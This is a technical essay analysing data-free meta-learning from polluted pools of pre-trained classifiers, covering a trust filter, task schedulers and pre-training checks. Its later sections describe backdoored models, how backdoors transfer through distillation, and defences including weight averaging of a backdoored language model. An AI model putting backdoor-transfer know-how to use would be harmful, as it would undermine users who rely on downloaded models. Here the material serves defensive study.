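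If the batch contains a single model, the gradient for weight j is 1 − p_j when j is that model and −p_j otherwise. Suppose a pool has five models with equal weights, so each has a probability of 0.2. The program selects model A and gets a reward of 0.50 against a baseline of 0.45. With a step size of 1, A's weight rises by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, and each of the others falls by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A's probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.208. A reward of 0.40 would have moved every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction.

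One round is weak evidence about any model. All models in a batch share the same reward, so a digit classifier selected along with three good animal classifiers gets credit for their work. The filter relies on many rounds with different batches to separate them. If the program draws one model at a time according to the probabilities, the average change in weight j is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_j]=p_j\,(R_j-\bar R)$$

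where R_j is the average reward after drawing model j and R̄ is the average over all draws. A model therefore gains weight if it does better than the current mix.

The baseline cancels out of this formula, which helps because an average of all past rewards lags behind current rewards as the meta-learner improves. Early in training, nearly every reward exceeds the baseline, so whichever model the program draws gains weight, regardless of its quality. Random draws spread these gains over the pool in proportion to the models' probabilities, so they have no effect on average.

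That protection disappears if the program always takes the models with the highest weights. In the 2023 version of the TDFML paper, the program selects models "with the highest weights" according to the text, but "based on" the probabilities according to the algorithm. Under the first rule, suppose a mislabelled digit classifier starts with the highest of five random weights. The meta-learner starts from scratch, so almost any material improves it, and the first three rewards might be 0.25, 0.28 and 0.30. The second and third rewards exceed the averages of the earlier ones (0.25 and 0.265), so the digit classifier's weight rises while the others fall. The program then selects it again, and the other four models are not selected until the reward drops below its past average. A reimplementation of the filter should therefore draw models at random according to the probabilities.

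### How noisy is a score on two tasks?

The printed margins of error, about 0.78 points for an average over 600 tasks, allow a rough estimate of the noise. If they are 95% confidence intervals, as is usual in this field, the standard deviation of accuracy is almost 10 points for individual tasks and about 7 for the average of two. If a program drew two fresh validation tasks each round, its rewards would therefore vary by about 7 points because of the choice of tasks alone. One batch of training is unlikely to change accuracy by nearly as much.

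The algorithm seems to use the same two tasks throughout. This removes most of the noise, but it bases the filter on ten classes at most. If those classes are all animals, the filter may favour animal classifiers over equally good vehicle classifiers. That is useful to someone whose target tasks are also about animals, but it would harm a user who needs a broad range of classes that the two tasks don't represent.

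In the experiments with falsely labelled models, the validation pictures, the good models and the final test all came from CIFAR-FS. The two validation tasks therefore gave the filter examples of the target kind of picture as well as correct labels. This fits the foreign-data explanation of the harm, since the filter can reject a digit classifier for being unhelpful whether or not its description is true. Validation tasks from a different source than the target might help much less.

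### What the filter adds

The table shows CIFAR-FS results for pools with falsely labelled models. The number in brackets is the gain over TDFML without the filter. In the last column, the pool grew to three times its original size during training.

| Pollution rate | 5-shot, with filter | 1-shot, with filter | 5-shot, growing pool, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.08% | 38.41% (+1.20) | 50.68% (+2.11) |
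| 20% | 50.66% | 37.23% (+1.31) | 49.84% (+2.65) |
| 40% | 49.72% | 36.52% (+1.55) | 48.94% (+2.72) |
| 60% | 46.71% | 35.81% (+1.95) | 46.27% (+3.46) |
| 80% | 44.84% | 34.90% (+2.39) | 44.41% (+3.26) |

In the journal version, Hu and colleagues report 5-shot gains of 2.27 to 3.82 points over PURER for the fixed pool. These gains also include the benefits of TDFML's memory and recombination; the filter itself accounts for 1.87 to 3.15 points. The 1-shot gains over PURER are 1.68 to 3.03 points, of which the filter accounts for 1.20 to 2.39.

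The filter also helps against low-accuracy models. At pollution rates from 20 to 80%, it added between 1.1 and 2.4 points on 1-shot tasks. On 5-shot tasks with the growing pool, it added 1.84 points at a 10% rate and about 3.2 points at rates of 40% and above. These gains are about as large as those against falsely labelled models, even though the low-accuracy models come from the right dataset, so the filter does more than recognise pictures from the wrong dataset.

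The filter adds very little computing time; its main drawback is that it needs labelled pictures. Ten thousand iterations take 2.70 hours with the filter and 2.65 hours without it, a difference that adds up to 18 minutes over a full run. The reward requires only forward passes through the meta-learner, and a single forward pass during image generation takes about 28 times as much computation.

The filter undoes part of the damage from pollution. On 1-shot tasks, TDFML scores 40.80% with a clean pool, and the filter recovers 33% of the drop from that score at a 10% pollution rate and 27 to 29% at the higher rates. The shares are lower in the 2023 version, between 13 and 20% on 5-shot tasks. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gains grow as pollution rises, but the losses grow too, so the share recovered stays about the same.

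All the gains have the same sign, so the filter probably has some effect. Their size is less certain, because the margins of error cover the choice of test tasks but not the choice of pool or the randomness of training. Between the two versions of the paper, the filtered 5-shot scores rose by 1.1 to 2.9 points, about as much as the filter adds. The ranking of the methods also changed. In the 2023 version, PURER without the filter scored 50.16% at a 20% pollution rate, more than TDFML with the filter (48.72%). In the journal version, filtered TDFML leads PURER by at least 2.27 points at every rate, so PURER scored at most 48.39% at 20%. Either the set-up changed or results vary a lot from run to run.

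Hu and colleagues also added the filter to PURER in the 2023 version. On 5-shot tasks, it raised accuracy from 50.16% to 52.18% at a 20% pollution rate and from 48.39% to 50.25% at 40%. On 1-shot tasks at the same rates, PURER with the filter scored 37.00% and 36.92%, slightly more than the 36.26% it gets from a clean pool. These differences are within the margins of error, so they could be chance, but the filter may also help by choosing the most useful of the good models. In that case, part of its gain would be unrelated to pollution. Running the filter on a clean pool would test this. If accuracy rose by two points there as well, the filter would be useful for choosing training material but not as a defence.

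### Does the filter find the good models?

Hu and colleagues track the robust sampling rate, the total probability that the softmax gives to trustworthy models, and report that it rises during training, up to 100%. This is the most direct evidence that the filter works, because it doesn't depend on comparing accuracy between runs.

Reaching 100% requires large differences between weights. In a pool of 100 models with 20 bad ones, the good models' weights must be about 3.2 higher than the bad ones' for a robust sampling rate of 99%. With 80 bad models, the gap must be about 6. Suppose drawing a good model leads to a reward five points higher than drawing a bad one. By the formula for the average change, the gap would grow to only about 0.6 after 300 batches of four models with a step size of 1. The robust sampling rate would then rise from 80% to about 88% in the first pool and from 20% to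 roughly 30% in the second.

A rise to 100% therefore takes more updates or a larger step size. The 2023 algorithm allows more updates because it makes new tasks in about 40% of its iterations, or about 24,000 times in a full run. With that many updates, even a one-point difference in reward would bring the rate close to 100%. A larger step size would be faster but would also magnify the noise in the reward. The published update rule has no step size, so reproducing the curve requires the code.

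A high robust sampling rate doesn't guarantee good training material. If the filter puts all its probability on four good models out of 80, the rate is 100%, but the meta-learner gets new tasks from only four models. The effective number of models,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

would reveal the difference. It is 80 if the filter spreads its probability evenly over the good models and 4 if it settles on four of them. The rate also measures exposure only when the program draws models according to their probabilities. If the program takes the highest weights instead, it could select nothing but good models while the rate is still at 80%, or select bad ones every time at the same rate.

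### Why accuracy stays below that of a clean pool

The filtered learner falls far short of a clean pool with the same number of good models, although the two should have similar accuracy if the filter ends up drawing only good models. At a 40% pollution rate under replacement, 60 good models remain, but the filtered learner scores 49.72% on 5-shot tasks, about the same as a clean pool of ten models (49.83%). At 80%, 20 good models remain, and it scores five points less than the clean pool of ten. At any pollution rate from 40% upwards, a user who could be certain of ten good models would do as well or better by using only those ten.

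One possible reason is damage early in training. The filter starts with no information about which models are bad, so in the first rounds the learner is as likely to train on any bad model as on any good one. It also keeps the result of every round, so each test of a bad model is also a harmful training step. But a meta-learner that readily forgets old tasks should also recover from old damage, and most of a 60,000-iteration run comes after the first few thousand iterations. Early damage alone is probably too small to explain a gap of several points, unless something keeps the bad tasks in training.

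TDFML's memory may do exactly that. It holds 20 tasks and fills by reservoir sampling, a method that gives every task seen so far the same chance of being in the memory. When task number i arrives, the program draws a random number from 1 to i. If the number is 20 or less, the new task replaces the stored task in that position, and otherwise the program discards the new task. The expected share of bad tasks in the memory after t tasks is therefore the average exposure over the whole run,

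$$\bar q_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}q_s$$

and not the current exposure q_t. Suppose exposure starts at 40%, falls steadily to zero by the middle of training and stays there. At the midpoint, the filter no longer draws any bad models, but a fifth of the stored tasks are still bad on average, enough to put a bad class into about two thirds of the recombined tasks. At the end of training, a tenth of the stored tasks are still bad. In the 2023 algorithm, about 60% of iterations train on these recombined tasks.

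The filter could correct this with almost no extra work. The program would have to record which model each stored task came from, then choose classes for recombination according to their source models' current weights. Once a model's weight became low, its tasks would soon drop out of training, even if they remained in the memory. Hu and colleagues apply the weights only when they select models for new tasks.

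PURER has no memory of this kind, but in the 2023 experiments the filter added about two points to both PURER and TDFML. That gain recovered 80% of PURER's 5-shot loss at a 20% pollution rate and 43% at 40%, compared with 19% and 13% for TDFML. PURER's shares are larger mainly because it had lost much less to begin with, although we would also expect them to be larger if the memory were the obstacle.

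Lost diversity could also contribute, if the filter concentrates on a few good models. The supply of good models may not be what limits the learner. The growing pool ended with three times as many good models, yet the filtered scores were 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than with the fixed pool. In clean pools, more models had brought clear gains. Perhaps the filter doesn't use the additional good models, or perhaps they arrive too late in training to matter. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues report the growing-pool results at the final stage of training.

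Part of the gap may also come from comparing clean and polluted results that were obtained or reported differently. The journal version has two clean results for TDFML on 5-shot tasks, 57.11% with recombination and 58.25% with a switch to blending pairs of classes later in training. The tables for polluted pools don't show which variant was used, or whether the results are BEST or LAST. If the polluted runs used blending, the filter recovers a smaller share of the loss, between 22 and 26% on 1-shot tasks. These uncertainties amount to one or two points, so they can't account for a gap of six to twelve points.

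A simple experiment could separate most of these explanations. After a full run with the filter, it would fix the learned weights, discard the meta-learner and the memory, and train a new meta-learner from scratch. If accuracy rises to nearly the level of a clean pool, the damage came from early training or from bad tasks in the memory. If it stays low, the weights either still favour bad models or concentrate on too few good ones. Retraining would double the computing time to about 32 hours, but it might also be a better way to use the filter.

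### Selecting models by their accuracy

An alternative is to keep the models with the highest test accuracy. If the user had reliable accuracy figures, this would remove the low-accuracy models, but it would not remove a digit classifier that scores very well on digits. Hu and colleagues tested this method in a pool of honest models from VGG-Flower, CIFAR-FS, CUB and MiniImageNet, which they list in order of increasing difficulty. The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks from each dataset.

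| Test tasks from | Selection by accuracy | Trust filter, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Flower | 66.51% | 72.22% |
| CIFAR-FS | 54.62% | 58.25% |
| CUB | 44.62% | 49.54% |
| MiniImageNet | 38.52% | 43.97% |

The filter's column is hard to interpret because it exactly matches the results for clean single-dataset pools, not only for CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet, as noted earlier, but for all four datasets and for 1-shot tasks too. Even if the filter selected exactly the right models, a separate run would produce slightly different numbers, because training is random and the filter needs time to learn. The column may have been copied from the single-dataset results, by mistake or as a stand-in for perfect selection. Until someone repeats the test, it is safest to read the table as a comparison between accuracy-based selection and a pool that matches the target. Read this way, the table supports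 the conclusion that accuracy is a poor guide to usefulness, but it provides no evidence about how well the filter handles a mixed pool.

Hu and colleagues' explanation, a bias towards easy datasets, also fits the table only in part. Flowers are the easiest dataset, so selection by accuracy should pick mostly flower models and do little harm on flower tasks, but the gap is largest there, at 5.7 points. Hu and colleagues also mention that the selected models are less diverse. This may be the more important reason, since twenty very accurate flower classifiers may have learned much the same features.

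### Weighting tasks when the data are available

Researchers had already used validation tasks to filter training tasks in ordinary meta-learning, where the learner has real data. *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2024) distinguishes methods for handling bad examples within a task from methods for handling bad tasks. Only the second kind addresses a problem like that of a polluted pool, where a bad model spoils a whole task.

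The method most similar to automatic model selection is the adaptive task scheduler (ATS) from *Meta-learning with an Adaptive Task Scheduler* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It is designed for noisy tasks and for small collections of tasks. In one example, from drug discovery, each task is to predict how strongly compounds act on a particular protein. For some proteins, faulty measurements had given every compound the same value, so there was nothing to learn from those tasks.

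ATS also uses REINFORCE with validation accuracy as the reward and a moving average as the baseline. But it doesn't keep a separate weight for each task. A small neural network, the scheduler, computes a task's sampling probability from two measurements. One is the meta-learner's query loss after adaptation. The other is the similarity between the gradients of the support set and the query set:

$$\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(S;\theta),\;\nabla_\theta L(Q;\theta)\right\rangle$$

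If the gradients on the support and query sets point the same way, learning from the support set also helps on the query set. A task with wrong labels in its query set has a high loss and low gradient similarity. A hard but genuine task may also have a high loss, but with high similarity.

The scheduler assesses tasks by their properties, so what it learns from one task carries over to others. TDFML's filter instead learns a separate weight for each model, so it has no information about a model that has just joined the pool. Hu and colleagues suggest a neural network as a possible extension of their selection rule.

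ATS's two measurements are less suited to falsely labelled models, though. A task from a mislabelled digit classifier has consistent labels and is easy to solve, so it would probably have a low loss and a high gradient similarity, just like a good task. Yao and colleagues prove that a scheduler lowers the training loss if it favours tasks with these two properties. This result is little help with polluted pools, because it could hold even for a scheduler that trained the meta-learner only on digits. The validation reward might still lead the scheduler to choose suspiciously easy tasks less often, but an attacker could use foreign pictures that are harder to tell apart.

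ATS also tests tasks more cautiously. It first trains a temporary copy of the meta-learner on the sampled tasks, measures the reward and updates the scheduler. Then it discards the copy, samples a new batch with the updated scheduler and trains the real meta-learner on that, so a bad task in the trial does no direct harm. TDFML could adopt a version that needs less computation. Generating images takes most of its computing time, so it could try the new tasks on a copy and keep the training step only if the validation score held up. With two validation tasks, this test would catch only severe damage in a single step, but it might also keep the worst tasks out of the memory.

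Yao and colleagues report that ATS improved on earlier schedulers by up to 13% on MiniImageNet and up to 18% in drug discovery. These are the best results across experiments with noisy tasks and experiments with few tasks, so they can't be compared with the filter's two or three points. The scheduler's behaviour is more informative. It tended to choose low-loss tasks when tasks were noisy, but difficult, high-loss ones when tasks were clean but scarce, so no fixed rule about loss would have worked in both cases.

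Nested MAML, a method by Killamsetty and colleagues, weights tasks instead of selecting them. According to *Towards Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (2024), it learns weights for tasks or single examples together with the meta-learner's starting point, by solving one optimisation problem inside another. *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* lists tasks from outside the target distribution among the problems the method is meant to handle, much like a digit classifier in a pool of animal classifiers.

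Weighting has an advantage over selection, because a weight that multiplies a loss does have a derivative. Suppose the meta-learner takes one step of size β on a batch of tasks with weights a_i and gradients g_i, and V is its loss on the validation tasks afterwards. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial a_i}=-\beta\,\langle\nabla V(\theta'),\,g_i\rangle$$

so a task should gain weight if its gradient points in the same direction as the validation gradient. Each task gets its own verdict from a single step. If a batch contains three good tasks and one bad one, the bad task can lose weight while the others gain, whereas the filter in TDFML gives all four models the same reward. The program could add up these verdicts for each model over many rounds, and use them to choose models as well as to weight their tasks. It would need an extra backward pass on the validation tasks, which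 is cheap compared with inversion. The verdicts would still depend on two tasks, so a model could do well by helping with those ten classes alone.

Some methods weight tasks in the opposite direction. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) changes MAML to minimise the loss on the worst-case task, for uses such as face recognition that must work for every demographic group. In a polluted pool, it could end up concentrating on the bad tasks, as other worst-case training can.

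## Can bad models be caught before training, even if built to look good?

Testing each model on a few labelled pictures per class before training begins would probably catch most of the falsely labelled and low-accuracy models in Hu and colleagues' experiments. A backdoored model would pass the same test, because it behaves normally unless a picture carries its hidden trigger. How much effort to put into such checks depends on how common bad models are, and the available figures provide only limited evidence of that.

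### Defects in public repositories

The companies and groups that develop machine-learning software maintain their own collections of models, and the defects in these models are mostly small. Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues compared 36 image-classification designs across four such collections in *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2022). They could compare published accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, for 35 of the designs. The gap between the best and worst versions of the same design exceeded 0.96 percentage points in 12 cases, and the largest gap was 2.62 points. The researchers did not rerun the models, so they would not have caught a false figure.

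They also found that the ONNX Model Zoo offered the network SqueezeNet 1.1 under the name of its predecessor, SqueezeNet 1.0, which needs more than twice as much computation. Such an error could annoy an engineer but would hardly affect a meta-learner. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a low-accuracy model barely beats guessing, and by that standard none of these discrepancies would make a model bad.

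Anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, where the main problem is missing information. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.2 million models on the site. Over 30% had no model card, the page where a maker describes a model, and another 28.9% had an empty card or an unfilled template. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% have no card, perhaps because it counts empty cards as missing, and that fewer than 15% of models state an accuracy. An earlier study, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), found no card for 60.38% of 55,280 models.

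Popular models are better documented. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,111 model cards, found that most models with substantial downloads have a card, though the cards vary in how much they explain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of a sample of 100 existing cards. But a user who needs a hundred classifiers for unusual classes won't find enough popular models.

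Undocumented models are untrusted but not necessarily untrustworthy, so the 60% figure is not a pollution rate.

Jiang et al. (2023), in *I see models being a whole other thing*, looked for model descriptions that are wrong. In one example, a typing error gave the wrong architecture for an NVIDIA speech-recognition model with about 15,000 downloads a month. They also trained a tool, DARA, to predict a model's type, meaning a family of designs such as BERT, from its layers and connections. On 4,108 Hugging Face models, its predictions matched the declared type 99.0% of the time. A wrong declaration would usually show up as a mismatch, so probably no more than about 1% of these models had the wrong type, unless the same mistake was common enough for the tool to learn it. However, knowing a model's type doesn't show which classes it recognises or how accurately.

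Malicious code is a separate problem. A harmful program in a model file can damage the user's computer even if the network classifies every picture correctly, and a digit classifier with false class names may contain no harmful code. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) reports that Hugging Face's antivirus scanner had flagged none of the 63,182 packages in an August 2022 snapshot of the site. Because the scanner detects only conventional malware and not backdoors in the weights, as the paper warns, this result does not measure the pollution rate.

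The closest parallel to false labelling comes from services that run models for customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial services that offer access to well-known language models, and finds some that appear to run a different model from the one they advertise. The rate of false labelling among such services would not apply to downloaded models, because an operator can swap models at any time, while a downloaded file stays the same.

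None of these studies reports a figure comparable with a pollution rate. To measure that rate, researchers would have to draw classifiers at random from a repository and test each on labelled pictures of the classes it is supposed to recognise. If about 5% were bad, a sample of about 460 models would estimate the share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Even a low average rate would not protect everyone, because an attacker targeting users of rare-bird classifiers could upload dozens of bad models labelled as rare-bird classifiers.

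### Ten pictures per model

Hu and colleagues reject testing every model in advance because, they say, the user lacks the data and the tests take too long. The second objection is weak, because testing a classifier on ten pictures takes ten forward passes, whereas inverting it takes hundreds of passes for every task.

The first objection depends on the classes. In the CIFAR-FS experiments, the pool covers 64 classes, so two labelled pictures per class come to 128 pictures. This is fewer than the 200 or so that the trust filter needs for its two validation tasks. Each five-class model then gets a test of ten pictures. If the user keeps models that classify at least six correctly, a model with true accuracy a passes with probability

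$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}a^k(1-a)^{10-k}$$

| True accuracy of the model | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 25% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 63.3% |
| 80% | 96.7% |

A falsely labelled model should do about as well as guessing, and Hu and colleagues' low-accuracy models all score below 25%, so the test would remove nearly all of both kinds. It would not expose a model with 60% accuracy whose maker advertises 90%, because detecting that gap takes more pictures.

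If a share f of the bad models and a share t of the good ones pass, the pollution rate falls from r to about

$$r'=\frac{rf}{rf+(1-r)t}$$

In a pool of 100 models with a 40% pollution rate and good models that are 80% accurate, testing would cut the pollution rate to below 1%. About 58 good models would remain, and usually no bad ones. TDFML reached 52.41% accuracy on 5-shot tasks with a clean pool of 50 models, compared with 49.72% for the trust filter at 40% pollution. Testing first would therefore probably work better than filtering during training, at least on this benchmark. It would also keep bad tasks out of TDFML's memory from the start.

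Outside the benchmark, users may lack the data to run the test. Two pictures of an otter are easy to find, but a user who turned to published models because X-rays are confidential may have no X-rays to test them with. Passing the test also shows only that a model's description is true. If models trained on unrelated data do harm even when labelled correctly, the user must still read the verified class names and leave out models that have nothing to do with the target.

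### Inferring what a model recognises

Unlabelled pictures can also reveal something about a model's classes. ProbeLog, a method by Kahana and colleagues, searches a collection for classifiers that recognise a given concept, such as "otter", without using the classifiers' descriptions or training data.

1. Run a fixed set of pictures, called probes, through every model. In the main experiments, these are 4,000 images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.
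2. For each output of each model, list its responses to all the probes. An output that stands for otters should respond most strongly to probes with otters or similar animals.
3. Use CLIP, the image-and-caption network mentioned earlier, to score how well each probe matches the word "otter". This gives a second list in the same order.
4. Rescale both lists to have mean zero and standard deviation one, then compare them on the k probes that best match the word:

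$$d=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\phi_{a_i}-\phi'_{a_i})^2}$$

Here φ is the list for the word, φ′ is the list for a model's output, and a₁ to a_k are the chosen probes. A small distance suggests that the output stands for otters. Using all 4,000 probes instead of only the best-matching ones reduced the accuracy of text searches among models from Hugging Face from 34.0% to 22.6%.

Kahana and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 models they trained on subsets of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and on 71 models they downloaded from Hugging Face. The table shows how often the first search result for a word was correct.

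| Probe images | Models trained for the test | Hugging Face models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 55.4% | 33.1% |
| Images from a text-to-image generator | 47.0% | 36.9% |
| COCO scenes | 43.8% | 34.0% |
| Abstract random patterns | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A random guess among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, so the probes reveal a lot. But when the method used COCO, more than half of the first results were wrong for both collections. The correct answer was among the first five results in 68.0% of searches of the trained models and 53.7% of the downloaded ones.

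These percentages measure success at finding a suitable output among as many as 85,000, not at detecting falsely labelled models. Checking whether a particular output fits its stated name should be easier, especially for a five-class model, which provides five outputs to compare with five names. Such a check would probably catch a digit classifier labelled as an animal classifier, but it might miss swapped otter and seal labels. Kahana and colleagues did not test this use, so a user would first have to measure the error rate on models known to be honestly labelled and on models given deliberately false names. The audit in *Real Money, Fake Models* was calibrated in a similar way, using three honest services and three that substitute another model.

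The method needs no labels, and 4,000 forward passes per model would take little time for networks as small as Conv4. For larger collections, Kahana and colleagues run a different random subset of probes through each model and estimate the missing responses from patterns across the collection. With this technique, running 4% of 8,000 probes on each model worked as well as running 15% without it.

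ProbeLog needs probes that resemble the classes in question. Kahana and colleagues note that COCO contains no medical concepts, so the method would probably struggle in the hospital example. ProbeLog also relies on CLIP to recognise the concept, so the user has to trust CLIP.

Someone who knows the probes in advance could build a model that responds to them as expected. A user can make this harder by choosing the probes at random after downloading the pool, since the model files can't change in response.

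### Structure, signatures and fingerprints

DARA needs no pictures beyond dummy inputs. Once it has extracted a model's structure, its fastest version classifies the model in 0.19 milliseconds, so a repository could check every upload. But it is much less accurate for more detailed descriptions, predicting the exact architecture correctly for 72.0% of models and the task, such as image classification or speech recognition, for 76.3%. Jiang et al. attribute many errors to models with nearly identical structures. Hu and colleagues' pools present the same difficulty, because an otter classifier and a digit classifier are both Conv4 networks and differ only in their weights.

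Other checks concern a model's origin. A digital signature can confirm who changed a file, but only 132 of the 63,182 packages in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, or 0.21%, had signed changes. Fingerprinting can link a copied model to its original. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a process in which the developer derives a fingerprint from the model and registers both with a trusted third party, which records the time. If a suspicious model later matches the fingerprint, the third party can use the dates to decide who owned it first.

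Such a record would help a user who trusts the original developer and wants to check that a download is the same model. It can't show that the original was good. Most classifiers from strangers also have no registered original to compare against.

### Why clean tests miss backdoors

A backdoored model's attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that it assigns to the attacker's chosen class. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten backdoored models on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image benchmark, using a different published attack for each. The models' accuracy on clean pictures ranged from 90.5% to 93.9%, and their attack success rates from 94.3% to 100%.

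A test on clean pictures would pass all ten, and ProbeLog would too, as long as none of the probes contained the trigger. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) gives the same reason why backdoored models are hard to detect.

The trust filter can also miss backdoored models, because its reward is accuracy on clean validation tasks. If a backdoored model's tasks help the meta-learner more than the average draw does, the filter will favour that model.

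### What reaches the student

A backdoor in a source model matters only if it survives training on that model's synthetic images. Hong and colleagues tested whether backdoors survive data-free distillation, in which a smaller student network learns to copy one teacher without the teacher's training data. Two of the three methods they compared create synthetic images with the teacher's help, and the third uses patches from a single large photograph. As a control, they trained students on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images.

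With clean pictures, the backdoors hardly reached the students, but each data-free method passed on three to eight of the ten with a success rate above 90%.

The table shows results for ZSKT, one of the two methods that use synthetic images. Each cell gives the student's accuracy on clean images, followed by the attack success rate. ABD is Hong and colleagues' proposed defence. The last row gives the averages across all ten attacks, calculated from their results.

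| Attack on the teacher | ZSKT, no defence | ZSKT with ABD | Clean pictures, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (grid) | 71.9% / 96.9% | 68.3% / 0.7% | 74.6% / 4.3% |
| Trojan 3×3 | 80.9% / 96.8% | 71.7% / 33.3% | 72.9% / 1.7% |
| Trojan watermark | 82.7% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 22.5% | 77.5% / 11.1% |
| Blend | 77.0% / 74.4% | 71.5% / 23.1% | 78.0% / 4.3% |
| Mean of ten attacks | 78.3% / 48.3% | 72.3% / 10.3% | 75.5% / 5.5% |

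Even without a defence, four of the ten backdoors had success rates below 20% after ZSKT. Hong and colleagues observe that triggers spread across the whole picture often fail to transfer. Transfer also fell when they replaced the 16-layer teacher with a 40-layer one. The success rate of the BadNets attack in the table dropped from 96.9% to 4.6%, and that of the Trojan watermark from 93.9% to 54.5%. CMI, the other method with synthetic images, has additional objectives to improve their quality, but the Trojan watermark still reached its student with 99.0% success.

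Hong and colleagues identify two ways the backdoor can pass from teacher to student. First, a method that searches for images on which the two models' outputs differ may find something like the trigger, because the trigger strongly affects the teacher's output but does not yet affect the student's. Second, the teacher's probabilities can carry the backdoor even when the images come from elsewhere. The method that uses patches from one photograph shows this, since the teacher had no influence on those images.

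### Defending the student

ABD has a separate defence for each route. The first, called the Shuffling Vaccine, makes altered copies of the teacher by shuffling the channels (the outputs of individual filters) in its last few layers. This usually destroys the prediction for a normal picture, which depends on many channels. A backdoor tends to rely on only a few, so its prediction is more likely to survive. For each synthetic image x, the program compares the teacher T with a shuffled copy T̃:

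$$s(x)=\log D_{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\Vert\,T(x)\big)$$

D_KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, so a low score means shuffling has barely changed them and the image is suspicious. ABD steers image generation away from such images, or gives them less weight if they already exist.

The second defence, Self-Retrospection, works on the student late in training. It looks for a single small change δ that, when added to many pictures, alters the student's predictions as much as possible. Then it trains the student to ignore that change:

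$$\min_\theta\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(S(x_i;\theta)\,\Vert\,S(x_i+\delta;\theta)\big)$$

Here S is the student, θ its weights and ε the largest change allowed. If the student has learned a backdoor, δ is likely to resemble the trigger.

In a test without the usual selection of good shuffles, the Shuffling Vaccine reduced the Trojan watermark's success rate from 93.9% to 57.0%, Self-Retrospection to 44.1%, and the two together to 22.5%. ABD needs only the teacher, and in one timed run it took about 3% longer than ZSKT alone.

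ABD's main drawback is that it lowers the student's accuracy, by about six points on average across the ten attacks. This happens even when there is nothing to remove, and the user can't know in advance whether there is. For one attack that had failed to transfer, with a success rate of 0.3%, ABD still lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 70.7%. All ten attacks predate ABD, so the results don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who knows about it.

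A student can be backdoored even when its teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma and Mitra (2025) show that tampered distillation images can produce a strongly backdoored student whose accuracy on clean images stays competitive. This matters to anyone who saves computing time by downloading synthetic images instead of inverting the models to make them.

### Merging as a risk and a remedy

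Model merging can also bring a backdoor into a clean model. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studies attacks in which the backdoor comes from a model that someone else supplied. But merging can also weaken a backdoor. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes cleaning a backdoored language model by averaging its weights with those of other models, such as ones from public repositories.

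A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose n copies of one base model have learned the same task through the same change s, and one copy also contains a backdoor, a further change b. The average change is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\big((s+b)+(n-1)s\big)=s+\frac{b}{n}$$

Averaging five models keeps their shared skill at full strength and shrinks the change made by a backdoor in only one of them to a fifth. Networks are not linear, so the attack success rate need not shrink by the same factor, but it may fall a long way. *Here's a Free Lunch* allows the other models to be either harmless or backdoored with different triggers, since the change made by each backdoor also shrinks to a fifth.

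Averaging works only if the models have the same skill but different backdoors. If their skills differed, averaging would also reduce each skill to a fifth of its strength. If several models share a backdoor, perhaps because their makers all started from the same tampered base model, averaging preserves it. A participant who anticipates the merge may also be able to build a backdoor that survives it, as the takeover of a plain average shows.

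### Backdoors in data-free meta-learning

Hu and colleagues did not test backdoored models, and Hong and colleagues' distillation results don't directly apply to meta-learning. In the distillation experiments, each student had one teacher and learned that teacher's classes. A meta-learner trains on a hundred models and then works on new classes, so the attacker's chosen class is usually no longer among the possible answers.

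Even so, both routes for a backdoor are present in TDFML. Its images are optimised to be hard for the meta-learner, which resembles ZSKT's search for disagreement, and it trains on the source model's full probabilities for new tasks. A strong response to the trigger might survive in the features. With ProtoNet, this response could push every picture with the trigger towards the same region of the feature space, and so towards whichever class centre is nearest. The attacker could then cause errors but could not choose which wrong answer the model gives.

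An experiment could measure this by adding the trigger to query pictures that the meta-learner classifies correctly and counting how many change class. Any added pattern will cause some errors, so repeating the count with a meta-learner from a clean pool would show how much of the effect is due to the backdoor. The experiment could also include the Shuffling Vaccine because it works on one source model at a time, though nobody has shown that it is effective on networks as small as Conv4.

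Another possible defence is to train several meta-learners on separate parts of the pool and take a majority vote. This works because the meta-learners all adapt to the same new task, whereas source models with different classes have no common answers to vote on. A user could divide a pool of 100 models into five groups of 20 and train one meta-learner on each. One backdoored model could then influence only one vote, so it could not overturn a majority of four to one. The user wouldn't need to detect the bad model, and the protection wouldn't depend on how the attack works. But five full training runs would take about 80 hours on Hu and colleagues' hardware. Each meta-learner would also have only 20 models to learn from, and the vote might not make up for the lost accuracy.
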